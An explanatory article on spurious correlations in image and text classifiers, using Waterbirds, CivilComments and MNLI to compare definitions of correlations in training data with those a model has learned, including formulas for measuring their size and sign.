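# Spurious correlations in image and text classifiers: how they are defined, and how a correlation in the data differs from one a model has learned

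## Classifiers, concepts and the Waterbirds example

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or online comments, into a fixed list of classes. Its builders fit a model to examples that already have the correct class attached, called the label. A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps predict the label in those examples but has no part in what makes something a member of the class. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes several in real images. In ImageNet, a large public image collection, most photographs labelled "butterfly" also show flowers, and most labelled "tench", a freshwater fish, show a fisherman holding the fish. The paper also cites neural networks that were meant to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens specific to particular hospitals.

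### From an input to probabilities

For each class *k* a classifier computes a raw score, the logit *z<sub>k</sub>*, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the classes. Taking exponentials makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one. If the two classes are landbird and waterbird, and a photograph of a sparrow gets the logits 1.5 and −0.5, the exponentials are 4.48 and 0.61, their sum is 5.09, and the probabilities are 0.88 for "landbird" and 0.12 for "waterbird". With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, so adding 10 to both would not change them. Because the probabilities add up to one, anything in the picture that raises the probability of "landbird" lowers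 the probability of "waterbird" by the same amount.

Neural networks usually compute the logits in two stages. Most of the network turns the input into an embedding, a list of numbers (often hundreds of them) that represents the image or text. The last layer then computes each class's logit by multiplying each of these numbers by a weight for that class and adding up the products. A linear probe is a single layer of weights trained on the embeddings while the network that produces them stays frozen. One could make a bird classifier in minutes by training a probe on the embeddings of an existing general-purpose image model, with one set of weights for each of the two kinds of bird.

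A toy example shows how the background can affect a prediction. Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, one for how conical the bill is and one for how much foliage the picture contains, and both equal 1 for the sparrow. If the landbird weights are 1.0 and 0.5 and the waterbird weights are −0.3 and −0.2, the probe returns the logits above, 1.5 and −0.5. If the foliage is removed but the sparrow stays the same, the second number drops to 0, the logits become 1.0 and −0.3, and the probability of "landbird" falls from 0.88 to 0.79. A real embedding seldom has one number that represents only foliage, so the effect of foliage usually can't be read from a single weight.

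### What training rewards

Where do the weights come from? In standard training each example has a loss, which for classifiers is normally the cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The sparrow costs the model −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. Had the label been "waterbird", the same prediction would have cost 2.13. Training then looks for the parameters *θ* that make the average loss over the *n* training examples as small as possible:

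$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln p_{y_i}(x_i;\theta)$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is an input and *y<sub>i</sub>* its label. Papers call the procedure empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.

The loss formula contains inputs, labels and probabilities, but no term for why a pattern goes with a label. Suppose 95% of landbird photographs show a forest and 95% of waterbird photographs show water. A model that ignores the bird and always assigns a probability of 0.95 to the class that usually goes with the background has an average loss of 0.20, compared with 0.69 for a model that assigns each class a probability of 0.5. Learning about backgrounds therefore lowers the loss, and this reduction counts the same as an equal one from learning about bills and feet.

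Training may not produce a model that recognises every bird, even though such a model would have an even lower loss, near zero. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason, using the example of a collection of images in which most cows stand on green fields and most camels in deserts. A large network can reach almost the same loss in several ways, and the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, typically finds one that uses little of the network's capacity. The colour and texture of grass are easier to learn than the features of a cow's appearance.

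Simplicity is probably not the full explanation, though. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images of birds against backgrounds, they found no particular bias towards either. The networks used the background as well as the bird, but they had learned the bird's features nearly as well as networks whose training data had no correlation between bird and background. A model can therefore learn a background cue just because it is useful, and still learn the bird's features.

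### Concepts and core features

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as a word or expression with a definite meaning. "Forest", "lake" and "firefighter" are concepts, and an input can show or contain them. This definition is narrower than "any pattern in the data". If one photographer mostly took pictures of gulls, a faint tint left by their camera could help a model predict the species, but the tint would not be a concept until somebody had words for it.

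A core feature is a property of the input that is part of the class's definition, such as the shape of a bird's bill. A class-neutral concept is not part of any class's definition. Păduraru and colleagues use the standard example of a forest, which correlates with landbird species. They want to keep the model from relying on it because it is unrelated to what the class means.

A concept is "class-neutral" if the label would stay the same without it. A sparrow over the open sea, for example, is still a landbird. The concept and the class may still occur together for reasons other than chance. Many landbirds really do live in forests, so a birdwatcher who sees a bird among the trees and rules out an albatross is reasoning well. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues similarly note that human vision relies on context, and they grant that camels are often in the desert for reasons unrelated to how the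 pictures were collected.

### How Waterbirds was built

In outdoor photographs, a bird and its surroundings appear together, so it is hard to tell which of them a classifier responded to. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, got around this by making their own pictures. They used the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection (CUB), in which each photograph comes with the bird's species and a mask marking the bird's pixels. They used the mask to cut out each bird, then pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. The resulting dataset, which they named Waterbirds, has 4,795 training pictures.

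Each bird is assigned to one of the two classes by its species. A bird counts as a waterbird if it is a seabird (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin or tern) or belongs to what Sagawa and colleagues group as waterfowl (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot or Pacific loon). Every other species in CUB is a landbird. The landbirds include sparrows, warblers, wrens, woodpeckers and hummingbirds, but also kingfishers, several of which live largely on fish, so the classes do not quite match where the birds spend their time.

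Even a list like this is easy to get wrong. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) builds a related test from the same photographs, and its table of habitats for the 200 species lists the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as water. All three are landbirds by the 2019 rule, so a model that correctly called the towhee a landbird would lose marks on such a test. A careless text search for terns may have caused the errors, since all three names contain the letters "tern".

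The scenes come from four categories in Places. Bamboo forest and broadleaf forest serve as land, and ocean and natural lake serve as water. Every land background in Waterbirds is therefore a forest, so a model that responds to it could be responding to trees, leaves or a lot of green.

Sagawa and colleagues put 95% of the landbirds in the training set on land backgrounds and 5% on water, and did the reverse for waterbirds. In the validation set, used for tuning, and the test set, they split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds. A group is all the examples that share a class and the presence or absence of a concept, so the two classes and two backgrounds give four groups.

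| Group | Share of its class in training | Share of its class in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 95% | 50% |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 50% |
| Waterbirds on water | 95% | 50% |
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 50% |

The pictures in the two 5% groups, such as a gull in a bamboo forest, are counterexamples to the usual pairing of concept and class. Without them, nobody could tell from a model's answers whether it uses the bird or the background, because either one would lead to the same answer on every picture.

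The same problem arises in embeddings. *SwordBench* (2026) needed a direction in embedding space to represent "land background". When its examples were sampled randomly, the direction aligned with the bird's features. To fix this, *SwordBench* compared landbirds on land with landbirds on water, so that the kind of bird stayed the same and only the background changed.

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. A classifier that uses only the background would be right on every landbird in a forest and every waterbird on a lake, and wrong on every counterexample. Its accuracy would be 95% on pictures mixed in the training proportions, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. On the test set its plain average would be 50%, because half the pictures there are counterexamples, so Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their share of the training data when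 they report an average. Average accuracies on Waterbirds may not be comparable across papers, since some may be weighted this way and others not.

Seven years on, the dataset is still in regular use; *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists it among four widely used benchmarks. *SpurLens* (2025), which looks for misleading cues in language models that also take images, notes that such a model may make mistakes on the dataset because a collage looks unlike any photograph it has seen, whatever the background shows. It also points out that the dataset suits models trained on its skewed images. A general-purpose model that has never seen the training set relies on associations learned from other data, which the 95% figure does not describe.

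### The same shape in text

Text classifiers have the same problem. CivilComments is a collection of about 1.8 million online comments, by Păduraru and colleagues' count, and the task is to tell toxic comments from the rest. The relevant concept is the mention of an identity group, such as a religion or a sexual orientation. Such mentions are more common in toxic comments than in others, but naming a group does not make a comment toxic. A classifier that has learned to associate the word "Muslim" with abuse may flag a friendly remark such as "My neighbour is Muslim and he mended our fence".

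The comments again fall into four groups, according to whether they are toxic and whether they mention an identity. The comment about the neighbour's fence is a counterexample, like the gull in the bamboo. But the identity words were written by the commenters as part of their sentences, whereas the birds in Waterbirds were cut out and pasted onto backgrounds. In an abusive comment, the identity word may name the target of the abuse, so no mask can separate it from the sentence and leave the rest unchanged.

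In both cases, a "spurious" correlation is real. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, defines a shortcut as a real statistical regularity in a model's training data that is useless or misleading on data from any other source. In Waterbirds, forests correlate with landbirds because Sagawa and colleagues put them there. That correlation is a property of the photographs and would exist even if nobody had trained a model on them. Whether a particular model would give "landbird" a lower probability if someone swapped the forest for a lake depends on the model, and two models with the same training set can differ.

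## How a spurious correlation is defined, in the data and in the model

Păduraru and colleagues define spurious correlations separately for datasets and classifiers. A dataset's spurious correlations are "class-independent concepts, whose presence in the samples greatly affects the class label distribution". A classifier's are concepts "causally unrelated with a class" whose presence in the input significantly changes the classifier's predicted probabilities. Checking the first definition requires only inputs and labels, while checking the second requires a model and inputs but no labels.

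### The two definitions as formulas

Let *C* be 1 if an input contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and let *Y* be the input's label. A class-neutral concept is a dataset-level spurious correlation if, for at least one class *k*,

$$P(Y=k \mid C=1) \neq P(Y=k)$$

The left side is the share of class *k* among the inputs that contain the concept, and the right side is its share among all inputs. Suppose a collection has 800 landbirds and 200 waterbirds, with 95% of the landbirds pictured in a forest, 95% of the waterbirds pictured on water, and the rest on the other background. Then 770 pictures show a forest, and 760 of those show a landbird. The share of landbirds is 80% overall but 98.7% among the forest pictures, so the forest satisfies the formula. The formula uses the share of pictures with a given background that show a given class, which can differ from the share of that class on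 that background. Although 95% of the waterbirds are on water, only 83% of the water pictures (190 of 230) show a waterbird, because landbirds are much more common.

The size of the shift also depends on how common the concept is:

$$P(Y=k \mid C=1) - P(Y=k) = P(C=0)\,\big[P(Y=k \mid C=1) - P(Y=k \mid C=0)\big]$$

If 99% of the pictures showed a forest, *P*(*C*=0) would be 0.01, and the shift could not exceed one percentage point even if every picture without a forest showed a waterbird. The difference in square brackets avoids this problem because it compares inputs that have the concept with inputs that lack it.

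For a classifier, let *p<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) be the probability it gives to class *k*. Let *x*<sup>+</sup> be an input with the concept and *x*<sup>−</sup> the same input without it. The average change in the probability is

$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p_k(x^{+}) - p_k(x^{-})\,\big]$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average over inputs. A class-neutral concept is a learned spurious correlation if Δ<sub>*k*</sub> differs from zero for some class, and the sign of Δ<sub>*k*</sub> makes it positive or negative for that class. In the toy example of the sparrow, removing the foliage lowered the probability of "landbird" from 0.88 to 0.79, so that picture would contribute 0.09 to the average.

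Averaging is a simplification, since Păduraru and colleagues only require the distribution of probabilities to change. If a concept raised the probability of "landbird" by 0.3 on half the pictures and lowered it by 0.3 on the other half, Δ would be zero even though the model responds strongly to the concept. Averaging the absolute change would detect this response.

### What the wording leaves open

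"Class-independent" must mean "class-neutral", the clearer term that Păduraru and colleagues use elsewhere. It can't mean that the concept is statistically independent of the class, so that knowing one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. The two sides of the first formula would then be equal, and no dataset could contain a spurious correlation.

However, the definition for classifiers requires the concept to be unrelated to *a* class, while the filter they use in practice removes concepts related to *any* class. For example, a daisy in the picture might raise the probability of "bee". A daisy has nothing to do with what makes an insect a bee, but the filter would discard it as a candidate because ImageNet also has a class for daisies.

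It is also unclear what it means for a concept's presence to change a prediction. One could compare the model's average predictions on natural pictures with and without a forest, or one could swap the forest for a lake in a single picture and compare the predictions before and after. The two methods can give very different results. In a collection with equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, 95% of the landbirds might be in forest and 95% of the waterbirds on water. A perfect classifier that ignores backgrounds would then give "landbird" an average probability of 0.95 on forest pictures and 0.05 on water pictures, a difference of 0.90, even though editing the backgrounds would not change its predictions.

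Comparing natural pictures therefore does not separate a correlation in the data from one the model has learned. Comparing only pictures of the same class helps, because a perfect classifier would then show no difference. But landbirds photographed in forests may still differ from those photographed on water, for instance by being half hidden behind leaves. Editing an existing example follows the wording of the definition more closely, if the edit changes only the concept. Păduraru and colleagues used both kinds of comparison in their tests. They added a phrase to existing medical notes, but for images they generated separate sets with and without the concept.

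It can also matter what counts as the concept's absence. Researchers often use CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, to train classifiers that tell blond hair from other hair. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) puts the share of women among the blond people at 95%. Păduraru and colleagues found no concept tied to "blond" in their classifier, and they explain that feminine features did not push it towards either class. However, their list of concepts for "not blond" includes "man". If every photograph shows either a man or a woman, a photograph without a man shows a woman. So if a man's presence makes the classifier favour "not blond", a woman's presence must make it favour "blond" by comparison. The two findings are compatible only if the comparison is with something that is neither a man nor a woman, which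 no photograph in the collection would show.

Finally, neither "greatly" nor "significantly" comes with a number. "Significantly" might mean statistically significant, or too large to be a plausible result of chance, but in a big dataset even a small difference can meet that standard. Suppose 8.0% of all comments are toxic, compared with 8.3% of the 100,000 comments that contain a certain word. The gap is about three and a half standard errors, so it would pass the usual tests, though few people would call it large. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), which presents a method for finding such patterns in text classifiers, sets explicit limits. It counts a model as relying on a pattern only if removing the pattern lowers the predicted probability by more than 0.03 on average and the drop is statistically significant. The 0.03 threshold is a choice, and a higher one could shorten the list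 of learned correlations even if the model stayed the same.

### Correlated in the data, relied on by the model

A class-neutral concept may or may not be correlated with a class in the training data, and a model may or may not rely on it. Examples of the four combinations are below.

| | The model relies on it | The model does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Correlated with a class in the training data** | Firefighters and "fire truck" in ImageNet | "Always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, and "contradiction", in MNLI |
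| **Not correlated with a class in the training data** | No tested example; a snowy background that the training set lacks would be a possible one | Whether a bird faces left or right, if the training program mirrors half the pictures at random (invented example) |

ImageNet's photographs of fire trucks often include firefighters. When Păduraru and colleagues gave a classifier trained on ImageNet a picture of a peafowl beside a firefighter, it labelled the picture "fire truck".

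MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether the second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from the first, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). Ravuru and Srivastava found that the odds of "contradiction" were about ten times as high when the premise contained "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contained "never" or "no". But their test did not show that either of the language models they trained on MNLI, BERT and RoBERTa, relied on this pattern. Other patterns linked to "contradiction" affected BERT but not RoBERTa, so a concept's column in the table can also depend on the model.

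Păduraru and colleagues suggest that a model may ignore a correlation that helps to predict the label if the correlation is harder to learn than the class itself. If a network can already recognise a sparrow from its bill, learning a subtle pattern in the background would do little to lower the loss.

The bottom-left cell is harder to fill, but examples are possible. If a concept never appears in the training set, *P*(*Y*=*k* | *C*=1) is undefined because there are no examples to count, but the classifier still assigns probabilities to pictures that contain the concept. The backgrounds in the Waterbirds training set are all forests, lakes and oceans, and a snowfield might raise a trained model's probability of "waterbird" because it looks like surf. Many classifiers also start from a general-purpose model trained on other data, and could inherit a correlation that their own training set lacks.

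Păduraru and colleagues looked for signs of such inheritance in an image classifier built on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The concepts that misled this classifier also misled networks trained on ImageNet without CLIP, so they argue that most of the correlations they found came from ImageNet and not from CLIP. This makes ImageNet a likely source but does not rule out a contribution from CLIP, and they call separating the two sources an open challenge.

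Core features don't belong in the table, although they can satisfy both formulas. Bill shape, for example, correlates with the class, and a good classifier relies on it. In two collections of film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava found sentiment words whose odds ratios with the label averaged about 5. These words correlate with the label because they express what the task measures, so Ravuru and Srivastava did not count them as spurious, a distinction they could not have made from counts of words and labels alone.

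### Other definitions in use

Ravuru and Srivastava define a spurious correlation in the data with the same inequality as the first formula, applied to a label and an attribute. The inequality doesn't include the meaning of the class, so read literally it would count the correlation between "brilliant" and positive reviews as spurious. They bring in meaning elsewhere, for example by asking a language model to propose only patterns that are not logically necessary for the task. Their definition also assumes that the attributes a model relies on are a subset of those correlated with a label in its training data. The bottom-left cell of the table is therefore empty by assumption, and their method would not find anything that belonged there, because it starts from correlations in the data.

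Some researchers call a feature spurious only after a classifier has learned it. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that a proper definition is difficult. It calls a feature correlated with a class if the feature often appears with the class but does not imply it, such as a bird feeder in photographs of hummingbirds. The feature becomes spurious when a classifier learns it as a feature of the class, and harmful when it can make the classifier predict "hummingbird" for a picture without one.

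Their formal condition for "correlated" is much weaker than their description, though. It requires only that some images show the feature with the class and some show it without. One photograph of each kind would be enough, even if the feeder were equally common in every class. The condition also admits any part of a hummingbird that other birds share, such as feathers.

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) use a similar definition in *Spawrious*, with the condition that neither the feature nor the class causes the other. Their dataset, also called *Spawrious*, consists of generated images of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. When they describe how they built it, they call the pairings of breeds with backgrounds spurious correlations, even though no classifier has yet been trained on the images. The paper therefore uses the same term for two different things.

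*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) uses "spurious correlation" for the data and "shortcut" for the model. It divides the features of an input into those that are relevant to solving the task in the intended way and those that aren't. A correlation between an irrelevant feature and the target is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The paper measures correlation from 0 to 1, so its notation does not distinguish a concept that raises the probability of a class from one that lowers it.

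They also distinguish spurious correlations by origin. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do, so the correlation between bird type and background is "world-induced", and an unbiased sample of the world's birds would still contain it. If a photographer had signed all the waterbird pictures and none of the landbird pictures, the correlation between signature and label would be "sampling-induced", and better sampling would remove it. The Waterbirds dataset mixes the two, because the tendency exists in nature but Sagawa and colleagues chose the 95% figure.

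In their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) define a spurious correlation as an association between a label and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of it. Read literally, this is contradictory, since a forest that appears with 95% of landbirds predicts the label rather well. Perhaps they mean that the forest adds nothing once you know which bird it is. Steinmann and colleagues object that the definition leaves out correlations without exceptions. If every landbird stood in a forest and every waterbird on water, the background would predict the label perfectly but still not be part of what makes a bird a landbird. The objection seems right, and the case matters because a model trained on such pictures could reach near-zero loss without learning anything about birds.

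| | The pattern in the data | The pattern once a model uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Păduraru and colleagues | Spurious correlation of a dataset | Spurious correlation learned by a classifier |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | Spurious correlation, or data artifact | Exploited feature |
| Steinmann and colleagues | Spurious correlation | Shortcut |
| Ye and colleagues | Spurious correlation | Shortcut |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | Correlated feature | Spurious feature |
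| Lynch and colleagues | Correlated, non-causal feature | Spurious feature |

All of these depart from an older meaning of the term. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other and the pattern is due to coincidence or a third variable that influences both. Bell and Wang give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both tidal range and the brightness of the night. Tides and brightness are therefore correlated, but changing the tide would not brighten the night. The correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but stable enough to predict tides from.

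Steinmann and colleagues apply the same idea to birds. A bird's characteristics influence where it lives and also determine whether it counts as a waterbird, so habitat and label correlate without either causing the other. This correlation is spurious both in the statistical sense and under Păduraru and colleagues' definition based on class-neutral concepts. Applying the statistical sense requires working out what causes what, whereas applying their definition only requires knowing what the word "landbird" means.

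### Who decides what belongs to a class

Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues point out that someone might want to classify the pictures by habitat instead of by bird. The background would then be the relevant feature, and relying on the bird would be the shortcut. A classifier that responded only to forests and lakes would go from the worst possible solution to the right one, even though neither the photographs nor the model's behaviour had changed.

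In Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues made the decision by listing species. Păduraru and colleagues automated much of it. They used a language model, Llama 3.1, to remove concepts that name instances of a class. They then used WordNet, a database of relations between English words, to remove obvious cases that Llama had missed. For Waterbirds, they looked up "bird" in WordNet and removed more specific terms, such as the names of particular birds, and more general ones.

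The surviving concepts show that such a filter does not settle every case. The list for "waterbird" includes "swimming". Many waterbirds swim, and some people would include swimming in the definition, but Sagawa's rule defines the class by species alone, so it treats swimming as class-neutral. The list for offensive comments includes "hate" and "troll". A moderator could reasonably say that hatred is part of what makes a comment offensive, in which case a classifier that responds to the word "hate" is at least partly working as intended.

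Whether a feature counts as spurious also depends on which classes are available. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of a man holding up a tench. ImageNet has classes for "tench" and "scuba diver" but not for "angler" or "person", and each picture gets a single label, so only the fish counts as relevant. If the photograph were relabelled under a new "angler" class, the man would become a core feature and the fish might become the misleading one.

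The correlations themselves, however, are matters of fact. People who define "waterbird" differently could still agree on how often each label occurs with each background, once the labels are given, and on how a given model responds when the background changes.

### Words that matter but do not settle the label

Some features in text help decide the label but do not decide it alone, so they fit neither description. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compare two examples. In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the director's name has no bearing on whether the review is positive. In the second example, the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", but with the "not" blanked out, nobody can tell what the label should be. Researchers had called both director names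 and negation words spurious.

To separate them, Joshi and colleagues borrow two quantities from the theory of causation. Let *X* = *x* mean that a text has the feature, and let *Y*<sub>*X*=*x*</sub> be the label the text would have had if somebody had given it the feature. The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are

$$PN = P\big(Y_{X\neq x}\neq y \mid X=x,\ Y=y\big)$$

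$$PS = P\big(Y_{X=x}=y \mid X\neq x,\ Y\neq y\big)$$

PN measures how often replacing the feature would change the label, averaged over texts that have both the feature and the label *y*. PS measures how often adding the feature would produce the label, averaged over texts that have neither. In both cases the rest of the text stays the same. Both quantities use the correct labels, so they describe the task itself, regardless of what any model predicts or how often the feature occurs.

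In their example of word overlap, the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor", which shares most of its words. Replacing "actor" with "teacher", "paid" with "liked" or "doctor" with "guard" in the hypothesis changes the label to neutral, but replacing "the actor" with "an actor" leaves it as entailment. If these four replacements were equally likely, PN would be 0.75. In practice, a language model can generate replacements that fit the sentence, and people can then label the results.

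"Spielberg" has a probability of necessity (PN) and a probability of sufficiency (PS) near zero, whereas "not" has a high PN for contradiction and a low PS. These values can change with the sentence. In a review that says a film "was on a similar level as Titanic", the praise depends on the title, so replacing the title could change the label. When the premise says the woman was happy and the hypothesis is "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'", "angrily" already contradicts the premise, so "not" is unnecessary.

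Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS, where PS is the probability of sufficiency, so a feature is non-spurious only if it is enough to produce the class in any context. They concede that this may be too strict, since context can modify the effect of almost any word, which would make all features spurious. The definition also gives "Spielberg" and "not" similarly high scores, so the probability of necessity (PN) is needed to distinguish them. A class-neutral concept should have both low PS and low PN.

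The idea also helps with CivilComments, where replacing "Muslim" in the remark about the neighbour who mended the fence would leave it just as friendly. But a comment that calls a religious group vermin is toxic, while the same comment about rats isn't. Mentions of identity are therefore class-neutral in some comments and necessary to the label in others, and treating them all as irrelevant would remove information that a moderator needs.

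Ravuru and Srivastava seem to disagree with Joshi and colleagues about negation, since they describe it as logically independent of whether one sentence contradicts another. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the feature. Changing "will not grow" to "will stay the same" removes the word "not" but keeps the meaning, and Ravuru and Srivastava's edits are of this kind. Deleting the word without replacing its meaning changes the label. A negation word can therefore be a spurious feature even where its meaning is not, and the same is true of "always" paired with "never" in the table above.

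This affects how one can test a model. For a director's name, one can swap in another name and check that the prediction stays the same. For "not", a good model's prediction *should* change if the meaning does, so a nonzero Δ is not evidence of a fault. A model is faulty if it ignores the rest of the sentence, for instance by predicting "negative" for every review that contains "not". This can happen even without a skewed training set, if the model never learns how "not" combines with other words, as in a double negative.

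One could instead keep the feature fixed and vary everything else, but the result then depends on what else varies. Joshi and colleagues tried this with two sets of sentence pairs that share most of their words without one entailing the other. One set came from MNLI, and the other from HANS, a collection written to expose reliance on overlapping words. RoBERTa-large got 93.6% right on the MNLI pairs and 56.2% on the HANS pairs, while the smaller BERT-base got 82.5% and 12.9%. Ravuru and Srivastava got similar results on HANS in 2026, when a smaller RoBERTa reached 74% on the full collection, which also includes the easier entailment pairs. But HANS also uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so some of its difficulty may have nothing to do with overlap, and low scores on it aren't a pure measure of how much a model relies on overlapping words.

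### Four grounds for objecting to a correlation

Bell and Wang studied what researchers mean when they call a correlation spurious. They searched Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and kept the 713 papers that had at least one citation and a free PDF. They drew 200 of these at random and kept 49 after discarding poor preprints and irrelevant papers, such as those on "shortcut connections", a component of some neural networks. They then added 16 often-cited papers from the bibliographies, for a total of 65.

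Both of them read all 65 papers and compared notes until they agreed on four grounds on which authors object to a correlation. They and an assistant then applied this list to the remaining 513 papers, of which 222 were relevant, bringing the total to 287. They report that the four grounds also covered the new papers. This is somewhat reassuring, although people who already have a list may be less likely to notice grounds missing from it.

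The most common ground for calling a correlation spurious was generalisation, meaning that a model should use correlations that also hold in data it has not seen. It appeared in 126 papers (44%), relevance to the task in 104 (36%), harm in 80 (28%) and likeness to human reasoning in 53 (18%). A paper could count under several headings. Only 12 of the papers Bell and Wang sampled (4%) used a causal definition, which is the sense the term has in statistics.

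The definitions of Păduraru and colleagues rest mainly on relevance, which depends on how somebody has specified the task. The other grounds, generalisation and human reasoning, also require decisions. No correlation holds in every possible dataset, so someone has to specify the data on which the model will be used. A classifier of street scenes might be used in another district or on another continent, and a cue could remain reliable in the first case but not the second. Using human reasoning as the standard raises the question of whose reasoning to use, because much of the psychology of vision is based on people in rich Western countries, and some of the findings change when researchers repeat the studies elsewhere. Many developers also want systems that outperform people, which may require cues that people don't use.

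Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder". This is true of the objection, and the four grounds for objecting can lead to different conclusions about the same correlation. Bell and Wang give the example of online abuse, much of which targets minority groups. The link between mentions of those groups and toxicity is stable, so it would probably hold in next year's comments, and someone who cared only about average accuracy might want a classifier to use it. But the classifier would then also flag harmless mentions. Bell and Wang cite research in which toxicity detectors often rated neutral uses of "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic. A site that deleted comments on that basis would silence some of the people it meant to protect.

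## Positive and negative correlation with a class

The sign of a correlation depends on the class as well as the concept. In the Waterbirds training set, a land background is positive for "landbird" and negative for "waterbird". Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, list the number of pictures in each group: 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds on land, and 184 landbirds and 1,057 waterbirds on water. Landbirds therefore make up 98.4% of the land pictures but only 14.8% of the water pictures. For a dataset, the sign for class *k* is the sign of the difference between two such shares:

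$$D_k = P(Y=k \mid C=1) - P(Y=k \mid C=0)$$

With land as the concept, *D* is 83.6 percentage points for "landbird" and −83.6 for "waterbird".

For a model, a correlation is positive or negative according to the sign of Δ<sub>*k*</sub>, which is consistent with how Păduraru and colleagues use the two words. Δ<sub>*k*</sub> is calculated without the dataset's labels, so its sign may differ from that of *D<sub>k</sub>*.

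### When the data and the model disagree

A concept can be positively or negatively correlated with a class in the training data and still have no effect on the model's predictions. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to classify pictures of a single coloured bar as horizontal or vertical. In the training set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green, so red was positively correlated with "horizontal". With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, and its predictions stayed the same when the researchers switched a bar from red to green. A network trained on photographs may be less likely to ignore such a strong cue, because features such as a bird's shape are much harder to learn than a bar's orientation.

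The sign of a correlation in the data can also be the opposite of its sign in the model, even if the model has learned the frequencies in its data correctly. For example, an invented collection might have 500 pictures of waterbirds, 475 of them on water, and 500 of landbirds, 25 of them on water. Boats appear only on water, in 95 of the waterbird pictures and 15 of the landbird pictures. Waterbirds make up 86% of the pictures with a boat and 46% of those without, so boats are positively correlated with "waterbird" in the data, but only because both are correlated with water. Among the water pictures alone, waterbirds make up 86% of those with a boat and 97% of those without. A model that had learned these frequencies, and had no other information about the pictures, would lower its probability of "waterbird" from 0.97 to 0.86 if someone added a boat to a water picture without one.

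ImageNet contains a case that looks similar. Photographs labelled "car wheel" almost always show part of the car's body, so the body is positive for "car wheel" in the data. But Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, found that models were on average 54.2% less accurate on the car-wheel pictures where the body was most prominent than on those where it was least prominent. They explain that a cue can be linked to several classes, and the car body is linked more strongly to ImageNet's classes of car than to "car wheel". A car body is a core feature of those classes, so it isn't class-neutral, and a model that predicts "car" for a picture of a whole car is hardly wrong. However, a class-neutral concept linked to two classes could have the same effect.

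### Two classes

With two classes, the changes in the probabilities cancel out, because the probabilities always add up to one:

$$\Delta_{\text{landbird}} + \Delta_{\text{waterbird}} = 1 - 1 = 0$$

A concept that is positive for "landbird" is therefore equally negative for "waterbird". In the scores that Păduraru and colleagues compute from a model's weights, a concept's positive score for one class likewise equals its negative score for the other. The accuracies on the two classes don't have this symmetry, because one is measured on pictures of landbirds and the other on pictures of waterbirds.

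The size of the change in probability depends on how confident the model already was. In the toy bird classifier, foliage adds 0.5 to the landbird logit and −0.2 to the waterbird logit, a difference of 0.7. This multiplies the odds of "landbird", *p*/(1 − *p*), by *e*<sup>0.7</sup>, or about 2. A probability of 0.50 would rise to 0.67, but one of 0.99 would rise only to 0.995. The change is positive in both cases because doubling the odds always raises the probability.

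This assumes that foliage shifts the logits by the same amounts in every picture. A deep network might respond differently to leaves behind a sparrow and leaves in front of a gull, and then the sign could vary between pictures even with two classes.

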